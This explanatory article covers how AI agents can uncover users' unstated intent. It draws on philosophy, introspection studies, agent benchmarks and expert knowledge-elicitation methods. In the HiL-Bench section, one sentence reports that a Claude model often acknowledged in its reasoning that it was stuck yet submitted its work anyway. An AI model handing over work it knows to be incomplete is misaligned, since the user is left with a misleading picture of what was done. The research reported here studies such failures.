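# How an AI agent can find out what a person wants before it acts

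## What is tacit intent, and why do instructions leave it out?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as booking a room, editing a file or sending a message. A person's request to an agent is often a single sentence, and it rarely includes their full intent, which is everything they want from the task, including limits and preferences they have not stated. Tacit intent is the part they do not, or cannot readily, put into words but would recognise if shown it.

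Designers of interactive software have dealt with incomplete requests for decades, mostly by limiting what users could request. Older systems compared the user's actions with a fixed set of plans and picked the one that fit. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, argues that current systems can no longer rely on this approach. People can now ask for anything they can put into words, and often no complete statement of their intent exists for a system to match.

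### One request and what it leaves open

Suppose a manager tells an agent, "Book an offsite for my team in March," meaning a team gathering away from the office. The agent can read calendars, search for venues, pay with a company card and email the team. Her request is underspecified, meaning that it fits several intents that call for different actions. She could want two days of planning at a conference hotel or an afternoon of bowling.

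The manager could supply some of the missing information at once if the agent asked her directly. Her budget is $6,000, one of the nine people on the team uses a wheelchair, and the last week of March is out because the quarter closes then. She left these facts out because they seemed obvious or did not come to mind.

Her taste in venues, however, is an example of tacit intent. She rejects a photograph of an airport hotel in a second and says yes to one of a farmhouse with one long table. But if the agent asks her beforehand to describe the right place, she says "somewhere nice, not too corporate", which rules out almost nothing. The agent does better to show her a few real venues and note which ones she accepts.

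The manager also hasn't decided whether the team should spend the trip planning the year or recovering from the last one, though she will care a good deal once she thinks about it. If the agent asks her directly, she will probably answer, but she may be making up the answer on the spot, and the agent will then treat a passing thought as an instruction. The agent would help her more by explaining what each choice involves, or by holding a booking that suits both and that she can still cancel.

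Ram and colleagues draw nearly the same distinctions. They call a gap "underexpressed" when the user has a specific answer in mind but has not conveyed it, and "indeterminate" when the user would accept some options and reject others but forms that preference only on seeing them. They treat tacitness separately, as a reason why people convey wants through examples and reactions instead of statements. They call a gap "underconstrained" when any reasonable choice will do, and this kind needs no remedy. For example, the manager does not mind which coach company drives the team, so asking her would waste her time.

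The agent can't tell these gaps apart, because the budget, the purpose and the coach company are all missing from the request. Ram and colleagues point out that a follow-up question may help one user state a preference and another discover one. They also found that current systems almost never separate tentative preferences from firm commitments. Such a system would give "maybe by the sea" the same weight as "step-free access".

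### Why people leave so much out

The same eight words would have been enough for an assistant who had worked with the manager for five years. That assistant would know about the budget and the wheelchair, and would remember the hotel that everyone hated. People who share a background leave out whatever they expect the listener to fill in, because spelling it all out would be slow and faintly insulting. Theories of meaning separate what an utterance states from what the hearer must infer, and most of what the manager wants for the offsite must be inferred.

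Leaving things unsaid causes problems when the listener lacks the background or fails to use it. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a framework for testing agents on requirements that users expect but never state, gives the example of a user who asks for Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment. An agent that silences everything follows the user's words but may block calls from emergency contacts, which the user assumed would still come through.

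The manager could write a longer request, but this helps only with things she can state, and only up to a point. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested prompts that included some of 60 plausible requirements and omitted others, across three tasks, with an automatic check for each requirement. The models often met unstated requirements, but inconsistently, and performance on these was more likely to degrade when the model changed than performance on stated ones. Relying on a model's good guesses is therefore risky, because the user gets no notice when they stop. Putting every requirement into one prompt made performance worse, because the models had trouble following long, complex instructions. That result depends on the models of the time, and the effect may be weaker now.

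A longer request helps even less with what the manager cannot state. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the standard account of why people know things they cannot state. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell", and his earlier *Tacit Knowing* (1962) describes how this happens. A cyclist relies on many small movements to keep her balance, but she attends to the riding as a whole. She can therefore describe the riding but say little about the movements, and she rides worse if she turns her attention to them.

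People can also recognise a face they can't fully describe. Any description of a friend fits millions of strangers, yet nobody confuses the friend with them. Polanyi mentions that the British police of his day kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but they used the result only as one clue among others. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of Gold, a suspected accomplice, Fuchs hesitated. He recognised Gold only when he saw a film of him walking.

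Polanyi was writing about skill and recognition, so his argument applies to a preference for farmhouses only by analogy. The analogy seems fair, because the manager picks out the right venue much as a witness picks out a face. The Fuchs story suggests that what she can recognise depends on how much the agent shows her. She may be unsure about a venue after reading a list of amenities, but sure once she sees photographs. Polanyi also thought that tacit knowledge could be partly uncovered. He wrote that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, though never all of them. Good interviewing can likewise help a person put part of a tacit intent into words.

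### How far people can report their own reasons

A manager who cannot describe the venue she wants may also be wrong about why last year's offsite went well. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gave reasons to distrust such explanations. In their best-known experiment, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but they explained their choice by features of the stockings and never mentioned position. When asked directly whether position had played a part, virtually everyone denied it.

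Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using a plausible theory of what causes such choices, rather than by observing how they made them. For example, when asked why they enjoyed a party, people say they liked the other guests, since that is why people generally enjoy parties. The manager's account of last year's offsite could easily rest on the same kind of theory.

A second experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, tested the idea more precisely. Participants read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five facts, such as whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They rated her on four qualities and then estimated how each fact had influenced each rating. Their estimates correlated 0.94 with the real effects for intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but −0.31 for how much they liked her. Outsiders who never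 saw the file, and only guessed how such facts would affect them, did about as well on every rating.

The main objection is that shoppers who cited quality may have described their decision correctly. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, restate an argument that Smith and Miller first made in 1978. Shoppers tend to examine goods from left to right. Suppose each of them followed the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last one, prefer this one". With identical stockings, the rule always leads to the right-most pair, but the shopper is still choosing by quality, and position affects only the order of inspection. If position counts as an unconscious influence here, Newell and Shanks remark, then so does the day of the week when someone views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related point that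 sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

Newer data also count against the strong claim. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose 100 times between two homes to rent, or two films, each described by nine attributes in a table. They estimated from the choices how much weight each person gave each attribute, and compared these weights with the ones the person reported afterwards. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy still judged the weights less accurately than the person did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-reports contain nothing but common theory.

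So the pessimistic reading of 1977 is too strong, but much of it still applies to the manager, because her position is much worse than that of these participants. They had the nine attributes in front of them, were told to notice how they were choosing, and reported on choices they had just made. She has to think of the attributes herself and predict what she will want. Morris and colleagues acknowledge both limits: influences that nobody spells out may be harder to notice, and their results concern only past choices. Even in their setting, only 35% to 47% of participants correctly identified the full method they had used to combine the attributes. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. People's ratings of their own self-insight did not predict their accuracy, so an agent learns little from how sure the manager sounds.

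Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own evaluations and plans better than any observer does, but doubted the reasons people give for them. This suggests that an agent should give more weight to a person's verdict than to the explanation. The manager's "no" to the airport hotel is good evidence of what she wants, but her reason, "too far out", is weaker, and an agent that acts on it may suggest an equally bland hotel in the centre of town.

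### Beliefs, priors and simulated users

The agent cannot tell the intent from the request alone, so it has to work with probabilities. Its belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible intents, and its prior is the belief it starts with. Suppose the agent's prior for the offsite is 50% planning, 30% team-building and 20% reward for a hard year, based on what managers usually want. The manager then mentions that the room must have a projector. Suppose a manager would say this 80% of the time if she wanted planning, 20% if she wanted team-building and 10% if she wanted a reward. Multiplying each prior probability by the matching figure gives 0.40, 0.06 and 0.02. Rescaling these to add up to one gives a new belief of about 83% planning, 13% team-building and 4% reward.

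Few agents keep such a table. If an agent is built on a language model, its belief may be implicit and visible only in what it does next. The prior matters either way. An agent that starts out 99% sure the manager wants a planning retreat has little reason to ask, and it will be wrong if the manager wanted bowling.

To test whether an agent's questions work, researchers need someone to answer them. Real managers are slow and expensive, so many experiments use a simulated user, which is a language model that plays the person and usually holds a hidden intent. The experimenter might give the model a card with the budget, the wheelchair and the preference for farmhouses, let the agent question the model, and then check the booking against the card. This makes the test cheap and repeatable, with a known right answer. But everything on the card is already in words, so unless the experimenter builds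 in some difficulty, the simulated user leaves much of its intent unmentioned but has almost none that it cannot express or has yet to form.

### Why the gap costs an agent more than a chatbot

If a chatbot misreads the manager, it produces a bad plan, and she can correct it in a minute when she sees that it involves bowling. An agent that settles on the same reading at the start searches for bowling venues, clears an afternoon in nine calendars, pays a deposit and sends the invitations. It may carry out each step competently, but every step is based on the first mistake. *Trustworthy agents*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes getting agents to pursue the right goals in the way users would want as one of the harder unsolved problems in building them.

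People also watch less closely as the work gets longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on use of the company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. The median stretch of unattended work by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. Among customers who built on Anthropic's models directly, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many.

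Only 0.8% of the actions in that data appeared to be irreversible, but a task contains many actions. If irreversible actions were spread at random, a task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are surely not spread that evenly, and nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where earlier versions of a file are often easy to restore. Mistakes in booking an offsite are harder to undo, because the venue may keep the deposit and the agent cannot take back an invitation that nine people have already read.

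## How well do today's agents find out what people want?

Most tests of AI agents don't measure how well they find out what people want, because the tests start from a complete task. A typical coding test describes the fault and checks the fix automatically, so an agent can get full marks without working out what anybody wants. An agent asked to "Book an offsite for my team in March" has to identify the task before it can do it, and a model that is good at one may be poor at the other. Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure how well agents identify the task, usually by hiding part of a complete task from them.

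### Picking the intended task out of fifteen

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, July 2026) scores agents on whether they find the right task, without having them carry it out. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step and sees only part of its situation. Here, the agent sees the conversation but not the task the user has in mind or how clear the user has become about it. On each turn, the agent either asks something or commits to a task, which ends the conversation. It has at most 15 turns.

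The tasks came from three existing tests, which cover buying a product on Amazon, producing professional documents such as a letter offering to buy a building, and doing jobs at a computer's command line. For each task, a language model wrote three opening requests, ranging from vague to concrete. When the hidden task was to buy a particular toy excavator, the vague request was "I need something to keep him busy", and the concrete one described a small child who loves construction vehicles and gets bored with quiet toys.

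A simulated user then answered the agent's questions in a sentence or two and volunteered nothing. After each exchange, another model with access to the hidden task updated what the user wanted, moving it closer to the target only if the conversation had raised the relevant detail. The simulated user therefore had something like a preference that formed during the conversation, which a fixed set of facts cannot provide.

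To score the agent, the researchers placed the true task among 14 similar ones. In shopping, the other 14 were the first Amazon results for the same search. In professional work and coding, a model made them by changing details of the true task, such as the size of a deposit. After every turn, the agent ranked all 15 in a separate thread, to keep the list out of the conversation. It succeeded if it ranked the true task first when it committed. Random guessing would succeed 6.7% of the time.

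When the opening request was vague, 14 models picked the intended task on average 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in coding. The models were three sizes of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro, five sizes of Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.1. A mid-sized Qwen3.5 did best in shopping, with 54%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in professional work, with 40%, and coding, with 61%. All the models ran with their reasoning, the private working-out before a reply, switched off or at its lowest setting, so full reasoning might have raised the scores.

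When users opened with concrete requests, average success rose to 88% in professional work and 78% in coding, but only to 28% in shopping. The low figures therefore measure success when a user starts out very vague, and are little guide to how often agents misread ordinary requests. Shopping probably stayed hard because even the concrete openings left several near-identical products to choose between.

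The results also support the distinction between doing a task and identifying it. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on the ordinary version of the shopping test, so they barely differ in skill. Yet the average rank they gave the true product when they committed ranged from 0.28 to 0.81, where 1 is first and 0 is last. In the other two settings, where skill varies more, it accounted for 43% and 50% of the differences between models, and Dai and colleagues trace a further 39% to something independent of skill.

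Some models hardly asked any questions. GPT-5.4, for example, chose a product within about two turns on average in every setting. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest Qwen, took six to eight turns and still found the right product only 16% of the time, so taking more turns does not by itself help a model that asks bad questions or makes poor use of the answers.

### People against models

When Dai and colleagues put people in the agent's place with the same unforthcoming user, the people did better than the models. Fifty paid participants each held one conversation with the simulated user about one of five products, then ranked the 15 candidates. They received the concrete openings, so their test was easier than the one that produced the 22% figure. They picked the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model, GLM-5.1, and about 25% for the median model on the same products and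 openings.

People's lead over the best model could be luck. The two figures have standard errors of 7 and 6 points, so the 11-point gap has a standard error of about 9. Their lead over the median model is less likely to be luck, but there were only five products, and the results varied widely between them. People found the right antacid 67% of the time, against 38% for the best model, and also did much better on a pair of wellingtons. On dog treats, all but one of the models beat them.

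People also did worse on a second score, coming below all 14 models. This score gives partial credit for ranking the true product near the top and deducts a little for each turn. People's low score may be because they chose a favourite and took little care in ranking the rest.

Dai and colleagues also gave the models the transcripts of the human participants' conversations and had them pick the product. Median success rose from about 25% to 49.5%, and eight models beat the people who had asked the questions. Only the conversations had changed, so the models could evidently recognise the right product once somebody had drawn out the relevant facts. This suggests that their weakness is in asking questions.

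That inference is sound for these 50 conversations, but they are limited evidence about agents in general because they all involve consumer products and a simulated user. The replay also doesn't show whether people asked better questions or only more of them. If people mostly asked more, a model that commits after two turns might close part of the gap by asking more questions first.

Dai and colleagues checked the simulated user against 75 real people, each of whom had in mind something they had bought. Three models found the product 41% of the time with these people and 42% of the time with simulated users built for the same products. The check covers only users who know what they want, because someone who has already bought the item can't go back to being undecided. GPT-5.4 took about 12 turns with these users, so it doesn't always act as quickly as it did elsewhere. All three models earned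 more partial credit when the researchers removed the component that updates the simulated user's intent, so the exact percentages depend on how the simulator works.

Training helped somewhat. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on simulated shopping conversations, rewarding it for ranking the right product high when it committed to an answer. On vague requests that it had not trained on, its success rate rose from 15.2% to 23.6%. The share of conversations in which it picked the wrong product while showing little uncertainty fell from 53% to 19%.

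After training, most of the model's confident errors became uncertain errors, whose share rose from 32% to 58%. The model was still usually wrong, but its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask again before it acts.

### How much success returns when the agent can ask

Three other studies had agents do the whole task, rather than pick from a list, with some information missing. The studies measured how much of the resulting drop in success the agents made up when they could ask questions.

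The earliest study, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), used 500 reports of real software faults. OpenAI's GPT-4o shortened each report to a vague summary that left out details such as error messages. Agents worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a simulated user who held the full report. Asking the simulated user increased the number of faults fixed by up to 74% compared with the summary alone, but no model fixed as many as it did with the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached about 80% of that level, the newer Claude Sonnet 4 reached 61%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

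In that comparison, the instructions forced the agents to ask. Without encouragement, they almost never asked. A second experiment mixed full reports with summaries and tested whether agents asked only when they needed to. Under the strongest encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose whether to ask 89% of the time. Llama asked nearly every time, whether or not anything was missing, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

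These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but agents should still do better by looking for an answer before they ask. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first, asked only about what it could not find there, and got about as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder got from six. Similarly, an agent that can read the team's calendars shouldn't ask the manager which days people are free.

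A shortened report may still contain everything important. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, February 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI, tests by experiment whether the missing information matters. A language model splits a complete task into pieces, such as the goal, a limit or the location of a file, and deletes one or two of them. Agents then attempt the shortened task several times. If they always fail, the missing information was critical, and if they always succeed, it was harmless. Mixed results put the task in a class between the two. In the offsite task, the manager's budget would probably be critical and the choice of coach company harmless.

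The researchers assembled 285 such tasks in tool use, office work and coding, and gave agents a simulated user who answers questions only about the deleted pieces. They also replaced some details with vague phrases such as "the file". Agents often responded to these with a confident wrong assumption, whereas they may notice that something is missing when a detail is simply left out. If that holds generally, the manager's "somewhere nice, not too corporate" could mislead an agent more than saying nothing about the venue.

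The models differed widely in how often they asked questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its tool-use runs, and in those runs a model acting as judge found the questioning excessive 38% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash never asked in coding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when its instructions described the user as a supervisor waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. Its gain from asking, measured in partial credit, was 26 points with the supervisor and 17 with the executive.

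An agent could in principle spot many of these gaps by reading the request closely. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, has 300 coding and database tasks whose gaps mostly appear once work is under way. Trained annotators put three to five of these gaps, called "blockers", into each task by removing a fact, making it ambiguous or contradicting it. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" in motor races, but nothing defines "quick". The researchers kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model usually passed it when given the answer to every blocker in advance.

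Agents in HiL-Bench can ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague gives the missing fact if a question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The table shows some of the results alongside those of Pu and colleagues. Success means at least one of three attempts passed, which is a generous measure because the manager gets only one booking.

| Study and type of task | Model | Everything stated | Information missing, no asking | Information missing, asking allowed |
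|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, tool use | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| Pu and colleagues, office work | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 32% | 39% |
| Pu and colleagues, coding | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| Pu and colleagues, coding | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| Trinh and colleagues, databases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 5% or less | 39% |
| Trinh and colleagues, coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 5% or less | 9% |
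| Trinh and colleagues, databases | GPT-5.4 | 86% | 5% or less | 17% |
| Trinh and colleagues, coding | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 5% or less | 1% |

Asking usually recovers part of the loss. GPT-5.2 appears to recover all of it in coding, but it scored 88% on 75 original tasks and 91% on 100 altered versions of them, so the two figures are not quite comparable. HiL-Bench is harsher partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. If the manager's request had been a HiL-Bench task, an agent that learned about her budget and dates but not about the wheelchair would have failed.

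Trinh and colleagues therefore also score the questions themselves. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that uncover a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that they uncover. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. Suppose the agent asks the manager four questions, and two of them each uncover a different one of her three unstated facts. Its precision is 50%, its recall 67% and its Ask-F1 57%. An agent that needs 50 questions to find four of five blockers scores under 15%, even though its recall is 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% on databases, the best result in the study, and 30% on coding.

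The models failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom noticed a gap and worked from false assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed the gap, but in 45% of one broad class of its failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

Asking questions at the start can't replace asking them along the way, at least in tasks with as many hidden snags as the database tasks. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the written request and let it ask questions, but withheld access to the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. It could not ask which of several similar columns the user meant until it had seen them. An agent planning the offsite may likewise have no reason to ask whether the whole team must attend until it finds two people on leave in every free week.

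### Right answers without good questions

In the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 79% of the coding tasks that had information missing, and it did no better when it could ask questions. It may have worked out the missing facts from the code or guessed them. A test that checks only the finished work cannot distinguish either case from good questioning.

MediQ is an older test in which a model is meant to gather facts about a patient before answering a medical question. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model of moderate size gets 60% to 70% of the cases right from the incomplete opening description, without asking anything. The final score is therefore a poor measure of how well a model asks questions.

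Huang and colleagues' own test, from August 2026, checks whether the agent's questions left only one possible answer. Suppose an agent has to identify an animal that it knows is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. It asks whether the animal has gills and learns that it does not. If it now answers "dolphin", it will be right about one time in three, and an ordinary test will count those correct guesses as successes. Huang and colleagues count even a correct guess as insufficient, because a penguin or a turtle would also fit what the agent has learned. They call this measure final sufficiency. They also reuse each problem with different hidden answers, so an agent gains nothing by always naming the most likely one.

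The test has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, and the models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several from the Qwen family. The models were good at noticing that something was missing. In the logic problems, they called an incomplete problem complete less than 1% of the time. But when a problem lacked two facts, they underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it. No model named the right pair in more than 40% of these problems, and telling models how many facts to look for helped only modestly.

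An agent with this weakness would ask the manager for her budget, ask nothing else and book a farmhouse with steps at the door. Continuing to ask seems to matter more than starting with a brilliant question. In logic problems that lacked two or three facts, agents whose second question was the first useful one did almost as well as those that started with a useful question, with a difference within 5 points for 12 of 14 models. Models also tended to learn more of what they needed when they spread their questions over several turns than when they asked the same number in one batch.

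Huang and colleagues also found evidence that questioning is not the only weakness. They gave different models the same finished dialogue from a game of Twenty Questions and had each name the hidden object. Stronger models did so more reliably, so some failures come from poor use of good answers. This is consistent with the replay of human conversations by Dai and colleagues, which showed that better conversations help a typical model, but not that every model draws the right conclusion from them. How much of the failure comes from poor questions and how much from poor use of the answers probably differs by task.

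The same games may help explain why the shopping result was hard to improve. Models ruled out most candidates quickly but struggled to separate the last few, which tended to resemble one another. An agent choosing among 15 products from a single Amazon search faces much the same problem.

### Products and newer models

Many people use these models through finished products, which add their own instructions and often their own tool for asking questions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in several such products on HiL-Bench tasks in May 2026. With default settings, the agents still seldom asked questions, sometimes because the product's instructions discouraged asking once work had begun.

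Stronger instructions to ask raised success from 7% to 53% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. Codex responded to being told that it must ask, whereas Claude Code responded more to being told not to treat patterns in existing code as an answer. A company can therefore change how much its agent asks without retraining the model, but it has to test which wording works.

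Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' public ranking for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, on 5 December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder led with 80%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77%, Grok 4.7 with 76%, GPT-6 Astra with 65% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59%. These figures appear to be the share of tasks a model completed in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38% on the ranking but averages about 24% in the original paper, so the set-up has probably changed and only scores within the ranking can safely be compared. Within the ranking, the best score has still roughly doubled in less than a year.

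Newer models do not always score higher. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32%, below GPT-5.5 at 40%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores below Claude Opus 4.7, though the margins of error overlap in both cases. Some of the overall rise in scores may come from training on similar tasks, since 200 of the 300 tasks are public. Newer models may also be better at guessing what a person wants. The researchers confirmed that the tasks could not be passed without asking, but they used early-2026 models to do so. Ranking agents by success also leaves out how many questions each one needed, which would matter to the person answering them.

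Some very capable models are still much better at doing a task than at finding out what the task is. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on a current version of SWE-Bench Pro, where the faults to fix are described in full, according to Scale Labs. It scores 57% on HiL-Bench, which takes its coding half from SWE-Bench Pro but requires the model to find out what the descriptions leave out. The tasks and the surrounding software differ, so the 42-point gap is not an exact measure of how much poor asking lowers the score.

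## How can an intake dialog draw out what a person does not say?

An intake dialog is a planned exchange in which the agent questions the person before starting work. The agent records the person's goals, limits and preferences in a brief, then works from it. The simplest intake is a list of plain questions. For the manager's offsite, such a list would bring out facts like the budget but little about her taste in venues.

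Programmers met this difficulty decades ago when they built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement from a set of rules. The rules had to come from specialists, who often made good decisions but gave few details about how they made them. Methods for getting this knowledge from specialists became known as knowledge elicitation. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* sorts them into studies of the expert's usual tasks, interviews, and artificial tasks that reveal reasoning without necessarily asking about it. Most give experts something specific to respond to, such as a past case or a pair of examples, so that they do not have to produce a general description from scratch.

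### Techniques from the expert-system years

In a structured interview, the interviewer works through prepared topics and asks the same kinds of follow-up questions about each. To study a surgical operation, an interviewer might ask a surgeon what it is for, when not to attempt it, what each step requires and what would make the surgeon choose differently. This recovers things the expert finds too obvious to mention, because the topics come up whether or not the expert thinks of them, but it misses anything the person who prepared the topics did not foresee.

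Thinking aloud avoids that problem because it doesn't use a list. The expert voices each thought while doing the task, and an analyst later studies the transcript, a procedure called protocol analysis. Speaking as the thoughts occur leaves the expert less time to invent a tidy explanation. But experts say little about their fastest judgements. If the manager thinks aloud while looking at the airport hotel, he or she may say only "no".

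Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method* describes the interview method of that name, which Klein, a psychologist, and two colleagues developed with fireground commanders for the US Army Research Institute. The expert picks a real, unusual incident and recounts it from beginning to end. The interviewer then goes back over it, first to put the events on a timeline and mark the moments of decision, and again to ask what the expert noticed at each of those moments, what they were trying to achieve, and what else they could have done. In a last pass, the interviewer changes a detail and asks what would have happened.

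Each pass through the incident gives the expert more cues for recall. A commander who would never list "the floor felt soft" among the signs of a dangerous fire may remember it when describing a particular house fire for the third time. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, explain that the incident should be unusual because many trained people can handle routine problems, so expertise often shows only in unusual ones. The manager has no comparable expertise in offsites, but an unusual case is useful for her too, because the agent would learn little from an uneventful trip about what she can't tolerate.

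In the repertory grid, which the American psychologist George Kelly devised in the 1950s, the questioner presents three cases and asks how two of them are alike and differ from the third. If the agent shows the manager a farmhouse, an artist's studio and a country-house hotel, she might say that in the first two "we'd have the place to ourselves". This gives the agent a contrast in her own words, ranging from private use to sharing with other guests. She says which end she prefers and rates several more venues on the same contrast. The agent then repeats the process with new sets of three until she stops producing new contrasts. The finished grid has a row for each venue and a column for each contrast.

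Noticing a difference is easier than composing a description, which is probably why the grid brings out things that a plain question misses. The opposite she gives for a word also clarifies what she means by it. She might use "informal" as the opposite of "stuffy" or of "well organised", and the two meanings call for different venues.

In a related technique, laddering, the agent arranges the person's answers in a hierarchy. It asks why private use matters to the manager to move up towards her goal, and how she would recognise private use to move down to something it can check in a listing.

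### How much experts leave out

Some of the best-known estimates of what experts omit come from surgery. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, then compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps compiled from detailed interviews. The experts left out about 60% of the list, including 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time.

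The researchers also interviewed the same three experts using cognitive task analysis, a family of methods that break skilled work into its steps and decisions. On average, the experts described 20 of the 46 steps when they recalled the procedure without prompts. With prompts, they described 31 but still missed about a third of the steps.

Three people are a small sample, and the list contains only steps that some surgeon managed to put into words, so the true omissions could be larger. They could also be smaller, because some of the "missing" steps may be ones that a particular surgeon does not take. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* repeats a common estimate that medical experts leave out about 70% of the decisions a task requires. The surgical study's 73% is close to that estimate, but it comes from a list of only five decisions.

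The knowledge recovered in interviews does seem useful. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, randomly assigned 26 trainees to learn the same operation from the usual lesson or from one built on interviews with six surgeons. The second group scored 17.75 out of 19 on a practical test, against 15.14 for the first. Part of the gap may have other causes, because one of the interviewed surgeons taught the second group, and those trainees practised with an aid drawn from the same interviews as the marking checklist. The wider evidence is more reassuring. A pooled analysis cited in the review of neonatal training found that teaching based on such interviews raised results by 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect.

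These percentages don't apply to the manager, because surgeons omit steps that years of practice have made automatic, while she books an offsite perhaps once a year. But she will probably also leave a lot out of a free description, and specific prompts will probably recover some of it.

### Which techniques recover the most

Software developers face a problem closer to the agent's, because they have to find out what users want from a program that does not exist yet. *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the experiments that had compared ways of doing this. Interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective. Thinking aloud, ranking and card sorting (grouping cards that stand for parts of the subject) tended to do worse.

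*Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, by Dieste, Lopez and Ramos, added 13 studies to the original 30 and reached the same conclusion. Laddering did almost as well as interviews and produced fuller information than sorting. "Scaling" techniques, which appear to include the repertory grid, were less efficient than unstructured interviews and harder to apply. An earlier study by Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, tested four techniques with eight experts in each of two fields. Thinking aloud was the least efficient, though it was commonly used.

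This evidence is decent support for making a structured interview the default, but it is weak on more specific questions. Davis and colleagues call their findings preliminary because researchers had rarely repeated the studies. Most studies in the update reported too little data to pool statistically, so Dieste and colleagues counted results for and against each claim. Only three of the nine papers they added contributed to the result.

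The reviews also give much of their weight to how much information a technique produces and how complete it is. By that measure, an interview that yields forty statements about parking and catering scores higher than a comparison of three venues that yields one decisive contrast, even though the contrast could easily be more useful for understanding the manager's taste.

Davis and colleagues found that the analyst's experience did not appear to matter, so a good list of questions may work even when the questioner, such as an AI agent, has no special skill. In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) argue nearly the opposite, that choosing the right questioner helps more than refining the procedure. They compared 20 explanations that an expert in fiction gave in conversation with 20 that the same expert wrote alone. Three AI models rated how natural the reasoning was, and the conversations averaged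 4.80 against 1.30 for the written versions. The written versions packed in more information, and the conversations had no reliable advantage in completeness.

That experiment can't settle the disagreement, because it involved only one questioner. Zou and Xu also served as the expert and the questioner themselves, and speech nearly always sounds more like live reasoning than an essay does. The experiment does support the narrower idea that a questioner helps to preserve the hesitations and rejected options that people edit out when they write. Gavrilova and Andreeva (2012), in *Knowledge elicitation techniques in a knowledge management context*, likewise argue that an organisation may need a separate analyst to draw out what its employees know, because the usual methods rest on idealistic assumptions about how employees behave.

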